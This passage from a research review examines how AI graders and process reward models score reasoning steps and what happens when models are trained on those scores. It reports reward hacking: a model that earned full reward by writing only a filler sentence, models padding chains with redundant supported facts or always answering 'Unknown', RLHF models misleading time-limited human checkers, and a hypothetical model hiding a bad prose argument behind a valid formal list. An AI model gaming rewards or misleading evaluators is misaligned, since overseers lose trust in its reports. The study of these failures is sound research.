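In every *LogicGraph* problem, the conclusion follows from the facts, so the claim to be proved is always true within the story. Yet the share of proposed proofs that were valid ranged from 8.5% for GLM-4.6 and 9.7% for GPT-5.1 to 90.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion was right could not have told these models apart.

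In one of the invalid proofs, a research team does its fieldwork in either spring or summer. A rule says that if the team does it in summer, it completes its study of wheat. Qwen3-235B-A22B concluded that the team completes the study without addressing the spring case. The conclusion is correct, because the problem contains the facts needed to cover spring, but the proof is invalid because it leaves them out. Wu and colleagues report that such failures of deduction were more common than misreadings of the problem. They suggest that models with a set conclusion to reach will invent an intermediate claim or skip a step to get there.

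The low percentages somewhat overstate the problem. A single missing citation fails a proof, and asking for as many proofs as possible encouraged models to continue after they had run out of good ones. Newer models would probably do better too. But the REVEAL benchmark shows a similar pattern on ordinary factual questions, where about half of the sampled claims without retrieved support were true. The second premise is therefore well supported, though the rate must vary a great deal between tasks.

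The first premise is also well supported for small models that answer without written reasoning, but it is less certain for the best current model graders. Written reasoning nearly removed Qwen3-14B's tendency to accept believable but invalid syllogisms, and most of the other studies measured only something close to plausibility. Still, model graders are known to give too much credit to incomplete proofs, as one would expect if a milder form of the bias remained.

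### When plausibility is good evidence

A defender of lenient graders can reply that plausibility is usually a sign of sound reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models confuse the two because most valid arguments in their training texts also have true premises. If so, the models have learned a pattern that holds in ordinary writing. Experienced teachers also rely on plausibility when they skim a familiar line of algebra and slow down at a surprising one.

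Valid steps from true facts can't lead to a false conclusion, so when a conclusion is obviously false, a grader should go back and look for the error. A true conclusion is much weaker evidence that the steps were valid, because a model can take an invalid step and still reach a true conclusion by luck or from memory. A grader therefore shouldn't skip checking a step just because it is plausible.

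The defender also argues that strict graders reject good work, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Ansari and Liza's check of cited premises in P-FOLIO rejected about 15% of the steps that followed from the given facts. Anyone who wants to reward sound reasoning will probably count these rejections as mistakes, though someone who thinks a missing citation deserves to lose the mark won't.

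So the choice depends on error rates. Let u be the share of steps that are unsupported. Suppose that moving from a lenient grader to a strict one lowers the rate at which unsupported steps pass by F, and raises the rate at which supported steps fail by G. The strict grader is better if:

u × F × (harm of a false pass) > (1 − u) × G × (harm of a false rejection)

For example, suppose a lenient grader passes 30% of unsupported steps and rejects 2% of supported ones, while a strict grader passes 5% and rejects 15%. These rates are invented, though the 30% is close to Qwen2.5-32B's result on believable invalid syllogisms and the 15% matches the P-FOLIO figure. If 100 out of 1,000 steps are unsupported, the strict grader prevents 25 false passes but adds 117 false rejections. The strict grader is then worth using only if a false pass does nearly five times as much harm as a false rejection. If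 the two errors are equally harmful, the strict grader is better only when more than about 34% of the steps are unsupported.

The lenient grader might be the better choice for giving students feedback, since false rejections discourage students and teach them little. But it might not be for selecting one proof from a thousand, because the selected proof could easily be one it wrongly passed.

An average false-pass rate can also mislead. When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-32B passed about 33% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 2% of those with unbelievable ones, an average of about 17% in an equal mixture. But if a candidate learned to avoid unbelievable claims, the same grader would pass about 33% of its invalid arguments. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run strict and lenient graders on the same real chains and report the false-pass rates for plausible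 and implausible steps separately, along with the false-rejection rate for sound steps with routine omissions. None of the studies discussed so far reports all of these rates.

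## What happens when models are trained on step scores

A wrong mark from a grader distorts one result, and if a model is trained on that mark, the mistake also influences what the model writes next. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure.

Human graders are vulnerable to this too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People who checked the models' answers in limited time accepted more wrong ones after this training than before, although the models hadn't become better at the tasks.

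### How a step score becomes a reward

The studies below all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and a grader gives each one a reward. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give the usual formula for comparing them:

advantage = (solution's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

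Training makes the words of a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. A trainer can combine the step scores into one reward for the whole solution or reward each step's words separately.

Suppose a model writes four chains for the Pump 7 problem, all of which depend on the unsupported claim that the pump has a gauge. Each chain's reward is its lowest step score. Three chains get 0.30, but the fourth gets 0.85 because its wording of the claim is more persuasive. The fourth chain has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes the persuasive wording more likely even though the claim is equally unsupported in all four chains.

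The advantages would be the same if the fourth chain had scored only 0.31, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. An error of 0.01 therefore has the same effect here as an error of 0.55. Having a sound chain in the group helps. If one of the three weaker chains had used the April test and scored 0.97, it would have had the highest advantage, at 1.19, but the persuasive chain would still have had a positive advantage of 0.80.

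Repeated training updates can amplify a small grading error. If a habit appears in 1% of a model's solutions and earns half a mark more than it deserves, it raises the average mark by only 0.005 when the scores are used just for measurement. But if each training update increases the odds of the habit by 10%, more than half the solutions will have it after 50 updates. These numbers are invented, and the growth depends on the grader favouring the habit consistently.

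### Step scores as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this with two families of process reward model for mathematics. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

#### Edits to existing solutions

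Before training anything, they had GPT-4o edit solutions and questions from ProcessBench, and measured how the edits changed the two 7-billion-parameter reward models' scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
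| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits keep the meaning, so a good grader should ignore them, and both models nearly did. Of all the edits, the inserted assumption is closest to S3. In one example, a solution about remainders gains a sentence with the new assumption that a and b are both greater than 20.

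Qwen's scores fell by 0.78 on average, but many fell by a full point while a substantial number hardly changed. Skywork's small average drop looks worse, but it is partly explained by the fact that the model estimates how likely a solution is to reach the right answer. A solution is still likely to do so if its remaining steps never use the false assumption. A score can therefore predict success reasonably well even when it is a poor measure of whether every step is supported.

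Tiwari and colleagues also found that optimised strings of text could greatly raise the scores the smallest Skywork model gave to flawed solutions. The larger Skywork model was more resistant, and Qwen's model resisted the attack.

#### Two training runs

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on the AIME 2024 problems. They used the step score as the only reward, so they did not directly reward the final answer.

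In the first run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model gave the rewards. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. A Skywork score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so a reward of 0.8 was far too high for these solutions.

In the second run, with the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had stopped solving the problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

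That sentence contains no mathematical error. Since the reward was the lowest step score, a chain of one harmless sentence could get full marks, while a real attempt risked a lower score at every step. Using the minimum prevents filler from making up for a bad step, but it doesn't require the chain to make progress toward a solution.

#### Where the 43% comes from

The model from the first training run wrote elaborate solutions, so the researchers tested how much of its higher reward came from style. They took its solutions to AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics.

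| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the average reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the part removed to style and the rest to content.

The split is approximate because the comparison doesn't include reworded solutions from the original model. If rewording also lowered their scores, habits learned in training would explain only part of the drop. Rewording had little effect in the earlier edit tests, but those used the larger Skywork model.

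The part of the gain that survived rewording may not reflect better reasoning either. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so the model may have learned to include content that seemed promising enough to earn credit but did not solve the problem. More than 43% of the gain may therefore have been undeserved.

#### Are these models "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari and colleagues' training runs are good evidence against using current process reward models as the only reward. But their conclusion that these models function as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" is too broad.

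Changing the numbers in a question lowered the average score given by Qwen's model by 0.85, even though the solution was just as fluent. A pure fluency detector's scores would not have dropped. It would make more sense to call the model an error detector with large gaps, since it caught many errors but gave full marks to a chain that had made no progress.

The averages for unrelated questions also fit poorly with the paper's description of them. According to that description, Skywork reliably penalised these mismatches, with score changes peaking near −0.8, while Qwen largely missed them. But the average score fell by 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen. Given Skywork's reported standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. Either the averages or the description must be wrong, so this test is weak evidence about what each model detects.

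The training problems also limit the conclusion, because AIME problems were far too hard for the small model. If every solution in a group is wrong, even a perfect answer checker can't direct training towards a right one. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the same rewards would stop a more capable model from improving. But the Skywork model did give high rewards to bad solutions, and a trainer could not have detected this from the reward alone.

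Finally, two model families are a small sample, especially since they failed in different ways. Skywork's scores encouraged the model to produce elaborate work that contained errors, while Qwen's encouraged it to do no work.

### Rewards for entailed steps

Li and Ng combined a step score with a check of the final answer. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), trains on questions that come with evidence from Wikipedia. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with that evidence and gives it 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The reward for a whole solution is:

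reward = answer mark (1 or 0) + average sentence score

FSPO then adjusts the advantage for each sentence, so it can discourage a contradicted sentence in a good solution or encourage an entailed sentence in a bad one.

| Sentence | In a solution with a positive advantage | In a solution with a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Neutral | Encouraged | Discouraged |
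| Contradicted | Discouraged | Discouraged |

The middle row matters most for unsupported steps. If the checker were perfect, the four sentences of the Pump 7 chain would score 1, 1, 0 and 1. S4 gets full credit because the facts entail that the pump is certified. With a mark of 1 for the right answer, the total reward is 1.75, compared with 2 for a completely supported chain. But if the other solutions in the group are mostly worse, the chain still has a positive advantage, and because S3 is neutral, training makes S3 more likely.

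Li and Ng had a practical reason not to penalize neutral sentences. Models often write interjections like "Wait" or "Aha" as they work, and no evidence could entail these. But the checker labels both a harmless interjection and a claim about an invented pressure gauge as neutral, so the rule can't discourage one without discouraging the other.

#### What FSPO improved

They trained three models on 2,000 factual questions with evidence and 8,000 maths problems, for which they used ordinary answer-based training. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base were:

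| Test | Before training | After FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| MATH-500, harder maths | 35.7% | 75.5% |
| HaluEval-QA, telling correct answers from invented ones | 48.0% | 83.0% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 38.2% | 58.4% |

Much of the improvement in maths probably came from practising maths rather than from the entailment scores. Li and Ng also compared FSPO with answer-only GRPO and with a version that added the sentence scores to the reward but did not adjust the individual advantages. FSPO outperformed both on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA, which suggests that directing credit to particular sentences helps more than only changing the total reward.

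Training with FSPO produced responses about as long as those from answer-only training, with higher factuality scores. There is no obvious sign of padding, although the formula could reward it, since an entailed sentence can earn credit even when the final answer is wrong. None of these tests directly measures how often steps sound right but do not follow.

### Supported steps that add nothing

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, worked with small models that answer questions about a supplied text. They first tested a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The text supported 67.4% of the model's answers, but only 6% of its reasoning chains were free of unfaithful sentences, meaning sentences that contradicted the text or lacked support in it.

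Some of those sentences hardly affected the answer, so the researchers identified the most influential ones by removing sentences one at a time and measuring how much harder the answer became for the model to predict. Even the most influential sentences were all faithful in only 39.1% of cases.

The FaithRL method gives every word of a solution −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence gets 1 when HHEM-2.1, the checker FSPO also used, finds that the text supports it, and −1 otherwise. Unlike FSPO's rule, this one should discourage S3 as well as contradicted steps.

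But the models found a way to earn these rewards without reasoning. They wrote sentences that the text supported but that added no information.

One training question was whether *Wild City* or *Codine* had the earlier-born director. The model identified the directors as Ringo Lam and Henri Colpi, then repeated this many times. It also mentioned *Codine*'s prize at Cannes several times and kept noting that one fact "aligns with" another. The chain included both directors' dates of birth, but the model never compared them. It concluded that Colpi and Lam directed the two films, without saying which director was born earlier.

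Training could encourage this. Suppose the checker accepts 80% of a model's attempted inferences and 99% of its restatements. An inference then scores 0.6 on average (0.8 − 0.2), while a restatement scores 0.98 (0.99 − 0.01). Restating facts is safer, even though it doesn't help answer the question. The empty sentence in the Qwen training run was an extreme version of the same strategy.

#### The penalty for redundancy

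Nie and colleagues responded with what they call an information gain penalty. Unlike ReCEval's information gain, it doesn't measure whether a step makes the answer easier to predict. It measures whether a sentence resembles something the model has already written:

1. Find the earlier sentence most similar in meaning to the new one, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
2. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the checker says the new sentence is supported, count it as redundant.
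3. Deduct 0.2 times the number of redundant sentences that have so far matched the same earlier sentence.

The first restatement of a fact scores 0.8 instead of 1, the second 0.6, and the fifth 0. The penalty can't take a supported sentence below zero, so repetition is still penalized less than an unsupported claim. An earlier version counted every similar previous sentence, but it penalized long chains too heavily and lowered the scores of useful steps that were related to previous ones.

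The new version has loopholes. If each paraphrase most resembles the one just before it, the count restarts each time and each sentence still earns 0.8. A supported but irrelevant fact also isn't penalized the first time it appears. In the Pump 7 problem, "at least one pump passed the April test" would earn full credit in an argument about valves.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the DeepSeek model. The table gives averages over five sets of questions. Accuracy is the word-overlap F1 between the model's answer and the reference answer.

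| Version | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the information gain penalty | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| Without a penalty for repeated word sequences | 74.1% | 54.7% |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% |

The information gain penalty helped by only one or two points. A simpler penalty for repeating sequences of words helped more, and resampling had the largest effect on faithfulness. In resampling, the program cuts a chain off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation. Training can then compare two solutions that differ only from that sentence onward.

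#### Did the reasoning improve?

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the reasoning before and after training. Among correct answers on NewsQA, the share of unfaithful sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. These results are more credible because the judge was not the model that supplied the rewards. However, this share can also fall if a model adds supported sentences, so the drop doesn't prove that the models made better inferences.

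Answer-only training was worse for the reasoning. As the DeepSeek model trained, it produced more faithful answers but fewer faithful chains of reasoning. This is to be expected if a right answer earns the same reward however the model reached it.

The comparison of final answers is harder to interpret because answer-only training lowered the DeepSeek model's average accuracy from 44.9% to 38.7%, which is strange for a method that rewards correct answers. FaithRL's lead of more than 23 points over that baseline may therefore be due as much to the baseline's weakness as to FaithRL's strength. For Qwen3-1.7B, the lead was 3.8 points.

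### When every step has to pass

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used a much more reliable way to check steps. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs that record each quantity and the quantities it depends on. A program could then convert a model's solution into a graph and compare it with the correct one.

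Their step score is the share of quantities in the correct graph that the solution derives correctly. A quantity counts only if its value and the quantities it was derived from both match the graph, so a correct number with no derivation earns no credit. Extra sentences don't increase the score. The score therefore measures coverage and also checks the links between steps.

They tried two ways of combining this score with the answer mark. One is a weighted average, and the other gives credit for the answer only if every step passes. In the invented solutions below, the average gives 20% of the weight to the answer and 80% to the steps.

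| Solution | Answer only | Weighted average | Every step must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, half the steps correct | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, nine of ten steps correct | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

The weighted average gives more credit for nearly complete work with a late mistake than for a right answer with half its reasoning missing. The stricter rule treats them alike because it returns to all-or-nothing grading, except that the reasoning must be right as well as the answer.

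The models were trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On longer problems, with 15 to 20 operations, adding the step check to training raised the share solved at the first attempt by 4 to 5 percentage points. The 20/80 average gave the best balance between right answers and consistent reasoning, and the stricter rule improved results further. Models trained with step checks also made fewer structural errors in their reasoning.

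Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if all the steps and the answer were correct. The new rewards used this same standard and the old one didn't, so some improvement was to be expected. The gain on longer problems is still encouraging, because those problems were outside the training range. But the models had only 100 million parameters and were trained entirely on artificial problems.

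The stricter rule would be riskier with an ordinary checker, because a valid solution would lose all its credit if the checker wrongly failed a single step. Using the correct graph largely avoids this risk here, but most real problems don't come with one.

### When answer credit is too rare

Requiring every step to pass can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. GRPO compares the rewards of solutions within a group, so if they all get zero, it doesn't favour any of them.

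Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) show in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* that training can go badly wrong when a model seldom finds a correct derivation. Their models had to work out a dish's price from a chain of comparisons with other dishes. In half the problems, the researchers had removed a necessary comparison, so the correct answer was "Unknown".

Answer-only GRPO taught all three tested models to answer "Unknown" every time. They got every unanswerable problem right and every answerable one wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Always answering "Unknown" is another safe response that lets a model avoid unsupported conclusions without solving the problem.

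To fix this, they added a correct derivation to each group of solutions as though the model had written it, so the group always contained something better than the failed attempts. Overall accuracy rose to 65.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, 60.6% for Qwen3-0.6B and 99.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. Starting with easier problems worked better for Qwen2.5-3B, which reached 94.1%, but did not help Qwen3-0.6B.

This isn't evidence for or against step scores, because these rewards still depended only on the answer. But it offers another explanation for part of the failure on AIME, since the small model in that experiment also had almost no correct solutions to learn from.

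### Why the results differ

| Study | What checked the steps | Role of the final answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues | Process reward models | None | Rewards rose while accuracy stayed near zero |
| Li and Ng | A model comparing sentences with evidence | Added to the average step score | Better results in maths and on factual questions |
| Nie and colleagues | The same checking model | Sentences could earn credit only if it was right | Fewer unfaithful sentences, but filler needed a penalty |
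| Zhang and colleagues | A program with the correct graph | Averaged with the step score, or credited only if all steps passed | Gains of 4 to 5 points, and more under the stricter rule |
| Liu and colleagues | Nothing | The only source of reward | Models gave the same response to every price problem |

The worst reward hacking occurred in the only study in which the final answer didn't count. An answer check would have kept the empty sentence from earning reward in the Qwen run. It would have helped less in the Skywork run, because with almost no right answers to reward, training might have stalled, as it did on the price problems before the researchers added correct derivations.

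The quality of the checker probably matters too. In the study with the strongest step check, a program compared values and dependencies with a known solution, so persuasive wording had little chance of affecting the reward. The other studies that scored steps used learned checkers. But the studies also differ in task, model and problem difficulty, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. To find out, someone would have to train the same model on problems it can sometimes solve, changing only the checker or the role of the answer.

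The Pump 7 chain ends with the right answer, so only the step checker can discourage its invented gauge. In the FaithRL study, the checker had 83% recall and 86% precision against human labels on 200 responses from the DeepSeek model. That is fairly good for measurement, but under FaithRL's rule an unsupported sentence gets a positive reward on average if it passes more than half the time. Training can therefore lead a model to write more of the few kinds of unsupported sentence that the checker usually accepts, even if the checker rejects most other kinds.

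## Ways to make graders require support

To stop a grader from accepting steps like S3, the unsupported claim that Pump 7 has a gauge, one can give it a marking scheme, have a solver check the steps, or train the grader on errors it tends to miss.

### Marking schemes for proofs

A marking scheme lists what a solution must contain and how many marks each part is worth. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests such schemes on ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems from 2022 to 2025. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem. Five experts then marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

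Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from each problem and its reference solutions. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. They used the schemes as a guide and could give full marks for a different method. When more than one expert marked the same proof, they agreed to within one point 87.5% of the time.

One problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its scheme gives 1 mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 marks for each of the three steps that follow. A proof that stops after the first of those three steps can get at most 3 marks, and one with a flawed final lemma at most 5. A proof with a minor gap, such as never using the fact that two roots differ, loses 1 mark. Naming a theorem or working through particular examples earns nothing. These limits make a scheme stricter than coverage, which credits a reference claim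 wherever it appears.

#### Which inputs helped

The researchers gave six models different amounts of help and compared the models' marks with the experts'. The table shows the results for two of the models. The error is the average distance from the expert mark, and a positive bias means the grader marked too high.

| What the grader saw | o3, error | o3, bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro, error | Gemini 2.5 Pro, bias |
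|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 2.11 | +1.50 |
| Plus reference solutions | 1.33 | +0.48 | 1.91 | +1.29 |
| Plus marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 1.14 | +0.15 |
| Plus both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.34 | +0.63 |

The marking scheme helped much more than the reference solutions did. Without either, o3 overscored the worst proofs the most, giving those worth 0 to 2 marks an average of 1.7 marks too many.

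Adding the reference solutions to the scheme led all six models to give higher marks, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average, but only o3 became more accurate. This may be because a grader that has a complete proof uses it to fill the gaps in an incomplete one, but the study didn't test this explanation.

The final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both inputs and takes the median mark. Its average error was 0.93, and 77.7% of its marks were within one point of the experts', compared with 75.5% for a typical single run. But ProofGrader used the same schemes as the experts. o3 was less accurate when the researchers gave it newly generated schemes, so agreement will likely be somewhat lower with schemes written from scratch.

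#### Choosing the best of several proofs

The researchers also had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and had experts mark them all. The proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 out of 7. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62, and an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. That judge did worse partly because it couldn't rank the proofs it accepted, which is unrelated to marking schemes. But o3 also chose much worse proofs when it marked from 0 to 7 without a scheme.

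Picking one proof from 16 puts much less pressure on a grader than training does. On average in the study, Gemini with both inputs gave its own proofs 1.42 marks too many but marked o3's almost exactly right. DeepSeek-R1 also favoured its own proofs, though o3 did not. A trainer who uses one model as both candidate and grader could therefore start with a biased reward.

#### RefGrader's five stages

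*RefGrader* starts from many reference solutions to each problem, collected from a maths forum. Gemini 2.5 Pro then works through five stages:

1. Group similar reference solutions together.
2. Find the group closest to the candidate's proof.
3. Break the matching reference solution into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. Divide 7 marks among them.
5. Look for errors in the proof, both directly and by finding contradictions with the reference, and then apply the scheme.

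The second stage makes a valid alternative route less likely to lose marks, provided someone has posted a similar solution. The first, third and fourth stages don't depend on the candidate, so a grader can save their results and reuse them.

The improvement was large, partly because single-pass grading had worked so badly. The researchers tested it on solutions to two 2025 olympiads that human judges had marked for the website MathArena. Only 32% of the single-pass marks were within one point of the judges', while giving every proof the most common mark would have put 56% within one point. The single-pass grader almost never gave an incomplete proof less than 3.

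The average error was 2.32 points with single-pass grading and 2.27 when the grader also had a similar reference solution but no scheme. The full five stages reduced it to 1.49, and a version that awarded marks for intermediate results reduced it to 1.26. On a second set, of 90 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the same version reduced the error from 1.76 to 1.20. Averaging repeated single-pass marks didn't consistently reduce the error, so the improvement probably didn't come just from using more computation.

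#### Whether a scheme stops gap-filling

A marking scheme can stop graders from filling gaps if it ties the conclusion to its support. For the Pump 7 problem, it could give 2 marks for citing the April test, 2 for applying the rule that pumps which passed are certified, and none for a conclusion reached in a way the facts don't support. A grader following this scheme would give the candidate's chain no marks.

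But suppose the problem instead said that Pump 7 was repaired in May and that every pump repaired in May has a gauge. The scheme might give 2 marks for showing that Pump 7 has a gauge. The candidate ignores the repair and writes S3, "since new valves come with gauges". The grader knows from the scheme which step to mark, but still has to decide whether S3 shows that Pump 7 has a gauge. A grader who finds the claim plausible could give both marks.

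ProofGrader made errors of this kind. The researchers examined 50 proofs for which at least two of its five runs were two or more points from the expert mark. ProofGrader tended to give too many marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. RefGrader's search for contradictions with the reference wouldn't solve this problem, because an unsupported step often doesn't contradict the reference.

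So a scheme limits how many marks a gap can earn but doesn't ensure that the grader will notice the gap.

Schemes can also make graders too harsh. ProofGrader sometimes counted one flaw twice or demanded too much detail, and it under-marked (12.2%) about as often as it over-marked (10.8%). *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also found harsh grading. In that study, o3-mini graded 30 real student submissions to a five-part proof question from a university course, using the instructor's solution and marking scheme.

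When grading solution quality, o3-mini agreed with graduate teaching assistants 67% of the time, and undergraduate assistants agreed with them 87% of the time. On the last part of the question, these figures were 33% and 93%. Mahinpei and colleagues report that o3-mini often found real mistakes but judged them more severely than the human graders did. It also took off marks when students skipped steps the course allowed them to skip or used approaches that differed from the instructor's. The study covered one question and one small model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but any grader that compares work closely with a marking scheme can be expected to have trouble with skipped steps and unusual methods.

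### Formal checks as grader or reward

A solver is unaffected by how plausible a step sounds, and in the *LogicGraph* study its verdicts matched the experts' more often than model judges' verdicts did. Plausibility can still affect how a step is translated into logic for the solver, so it matters what gets translated and who translates it.

#### Translating each step

Feng and colleagues' checker, VeriCoT, translates each step into logic and supplies missing premises where it can. Besides contradictions, it reports a step as "ungrounded" if it can't find premises that would support it, and as "untranslatable" if the step doesn't fit the kind of logic it handles or the formula still has errors after several attempts. VeriCoT should report S3 as ungrounded, unless it supplies "new valves come with gauges" as common knowledge.

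Separating untranslatable steps from bad ones is useful, but a grader still has to mark the untranslatable ones. Failing them penalises candidates for their wording, while passing them could teach a model in training to put its doubtful claims into sentences that don't translate.

#### Rewarding chains that a prover can verify

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use a formal check as a training reward. They first asked a 7-billion-parameter model to write out its steps and then add proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Few of the proofs were valid Lean code.

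They then asked for something easier, which they call PRoSFI. Alongside its written reasoning, the model produces a structured list of steps. Each entry names the premises it uses (fewer than five), the rule of logic it applies and its conclusion as a formula. The model doesn't have to prove the entry, because an automatic prover does that. The reward depends on the result:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
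| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, but at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This is a softer version of giving credit for the answer only if every step passes. It also removes the reward for persuasive wording. Suppose a model writes four Pump 7 chains that list the gauge as following from the new valve. All four would score 0.3, so GRPO, the training method that compares solutions to the same problem, would not favour the most persuasive one. If one of the four used the April test instead, it would score 1.0, and training would favour it.

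Chen and colleagues report that PRoSFI made the model's reasoning more reliable without lowering its accuracy. They used another language model to judge soundness, since expert checks would have been too expensive. They also point out that a fully verified list doesn't guarantee a sound argument, because the list may leave out part of the written reasoning.

#### VeriLogic

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each problem into Lean premises and a statement P. The model then argues for each of three possible answers: that P is true, that P is false, and that the premises don't settle it. It includes a Lean proof whenever it claims that P is provably true or provably false, and finally chooses one answer.

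The whole response earns credit for a correct answer and the correct format. Each argument earns separate credit for a correct verdict and for consistency with the rest of the response. The first two arguments can also earn credit for a proof that Lean accepts. If the verdict that P is true is correct but the proof fails, that argument gets credit only for the verdict. Training applies each argument's reward only to that argument's words. At test time, the model can use Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof up to three times.

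The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original problems, no training | 80.7% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no training | 90.0% |
| Translated, trained on random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translated, trained on answer and format | 92.7% |
| Translated, trained with rewards for each argument as well | 93.7% |
| The same, with repairs at test time | 96.5% |

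Most of the improvement came from translating the problems, and repairs added nearly three points. The rewards for separate arguments, which include the credit for verified proofs, added only about one point. Even random rewards produced most of the gain that answer-based training did. The complete system helped weaker models more, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 56.5% to 67.4% and Qwen3-4B from 76.7% to 90.4% on translated problems.

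The separate rewards can affect training, because accuracy fell to 72.8% when the researchers swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments. But these results all measure final answers, so they don't show whether the model wrote fewer unsupported steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards don't verify every step of the written reasoning.

#### What can get past a formal check

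VeriLogic's test problems all had to be translatable into Lean, and those with the answer "true" or "false" also needed a proof that Lean accepted. The accuracy figures therefore exclude text that can't be translated into Lean, which could be a large part of ordinary writing. Even some of the logic proofs in P-FOLIO were hard to translate.

A successful translation can also change the meaning. In the earlier example, a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down aeroplane. Most readers would conclude that the person is outdoors, but no Lean proof can establish this unless the translator adds a premise about where such things happen. The solver treats that premise like any other. The translator, rather than the grader, has then filled the gap in the reasoning, and this is harder to notice.

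Chen and colleagues point out that Lean accepts any correctly formed translation, whether or not it matches the original text. The share of translations that Lean accepted rose from 58.0% to 99.6% over VeriLogic's rounds of repair, but this increase doesn't show that more of them matched the text.

A model in training might learn to exploit this weakness, and how it could do so depends on who writes the formulas. Under PRoSFI, the trained model writes both the prose and the formal list. It could make a bad argument from the gauge in its prose, list a sound argument from the April test, and earn the full reward. Anyone who read only the prose would see only the bad argument.

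With a separate translator, the model might learn phrases, such as "as is standard for these valves", that lead the translator to add a missing premise. Translating the problem before training and rejecting any premise added later would prevent this. But that rule would also reject steps that rely on common knowledge.

### Training graders on harder errors

Changing the grader's training data avoids translation altogether. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B against each other. One, the generator, takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into a wrong step that looks right. The other is a process reward model, which has to judge the result. A program compares the altered step with the original to decide whether it really is wrong, and both models receive rewards:

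| Altered step | Reward model accepts it | Reward model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Generator +1, reward model −1 | Generator 0, reward model +1 |
| Still right | Generator −1, reward model +1 | Generator −1, reward model −1 |

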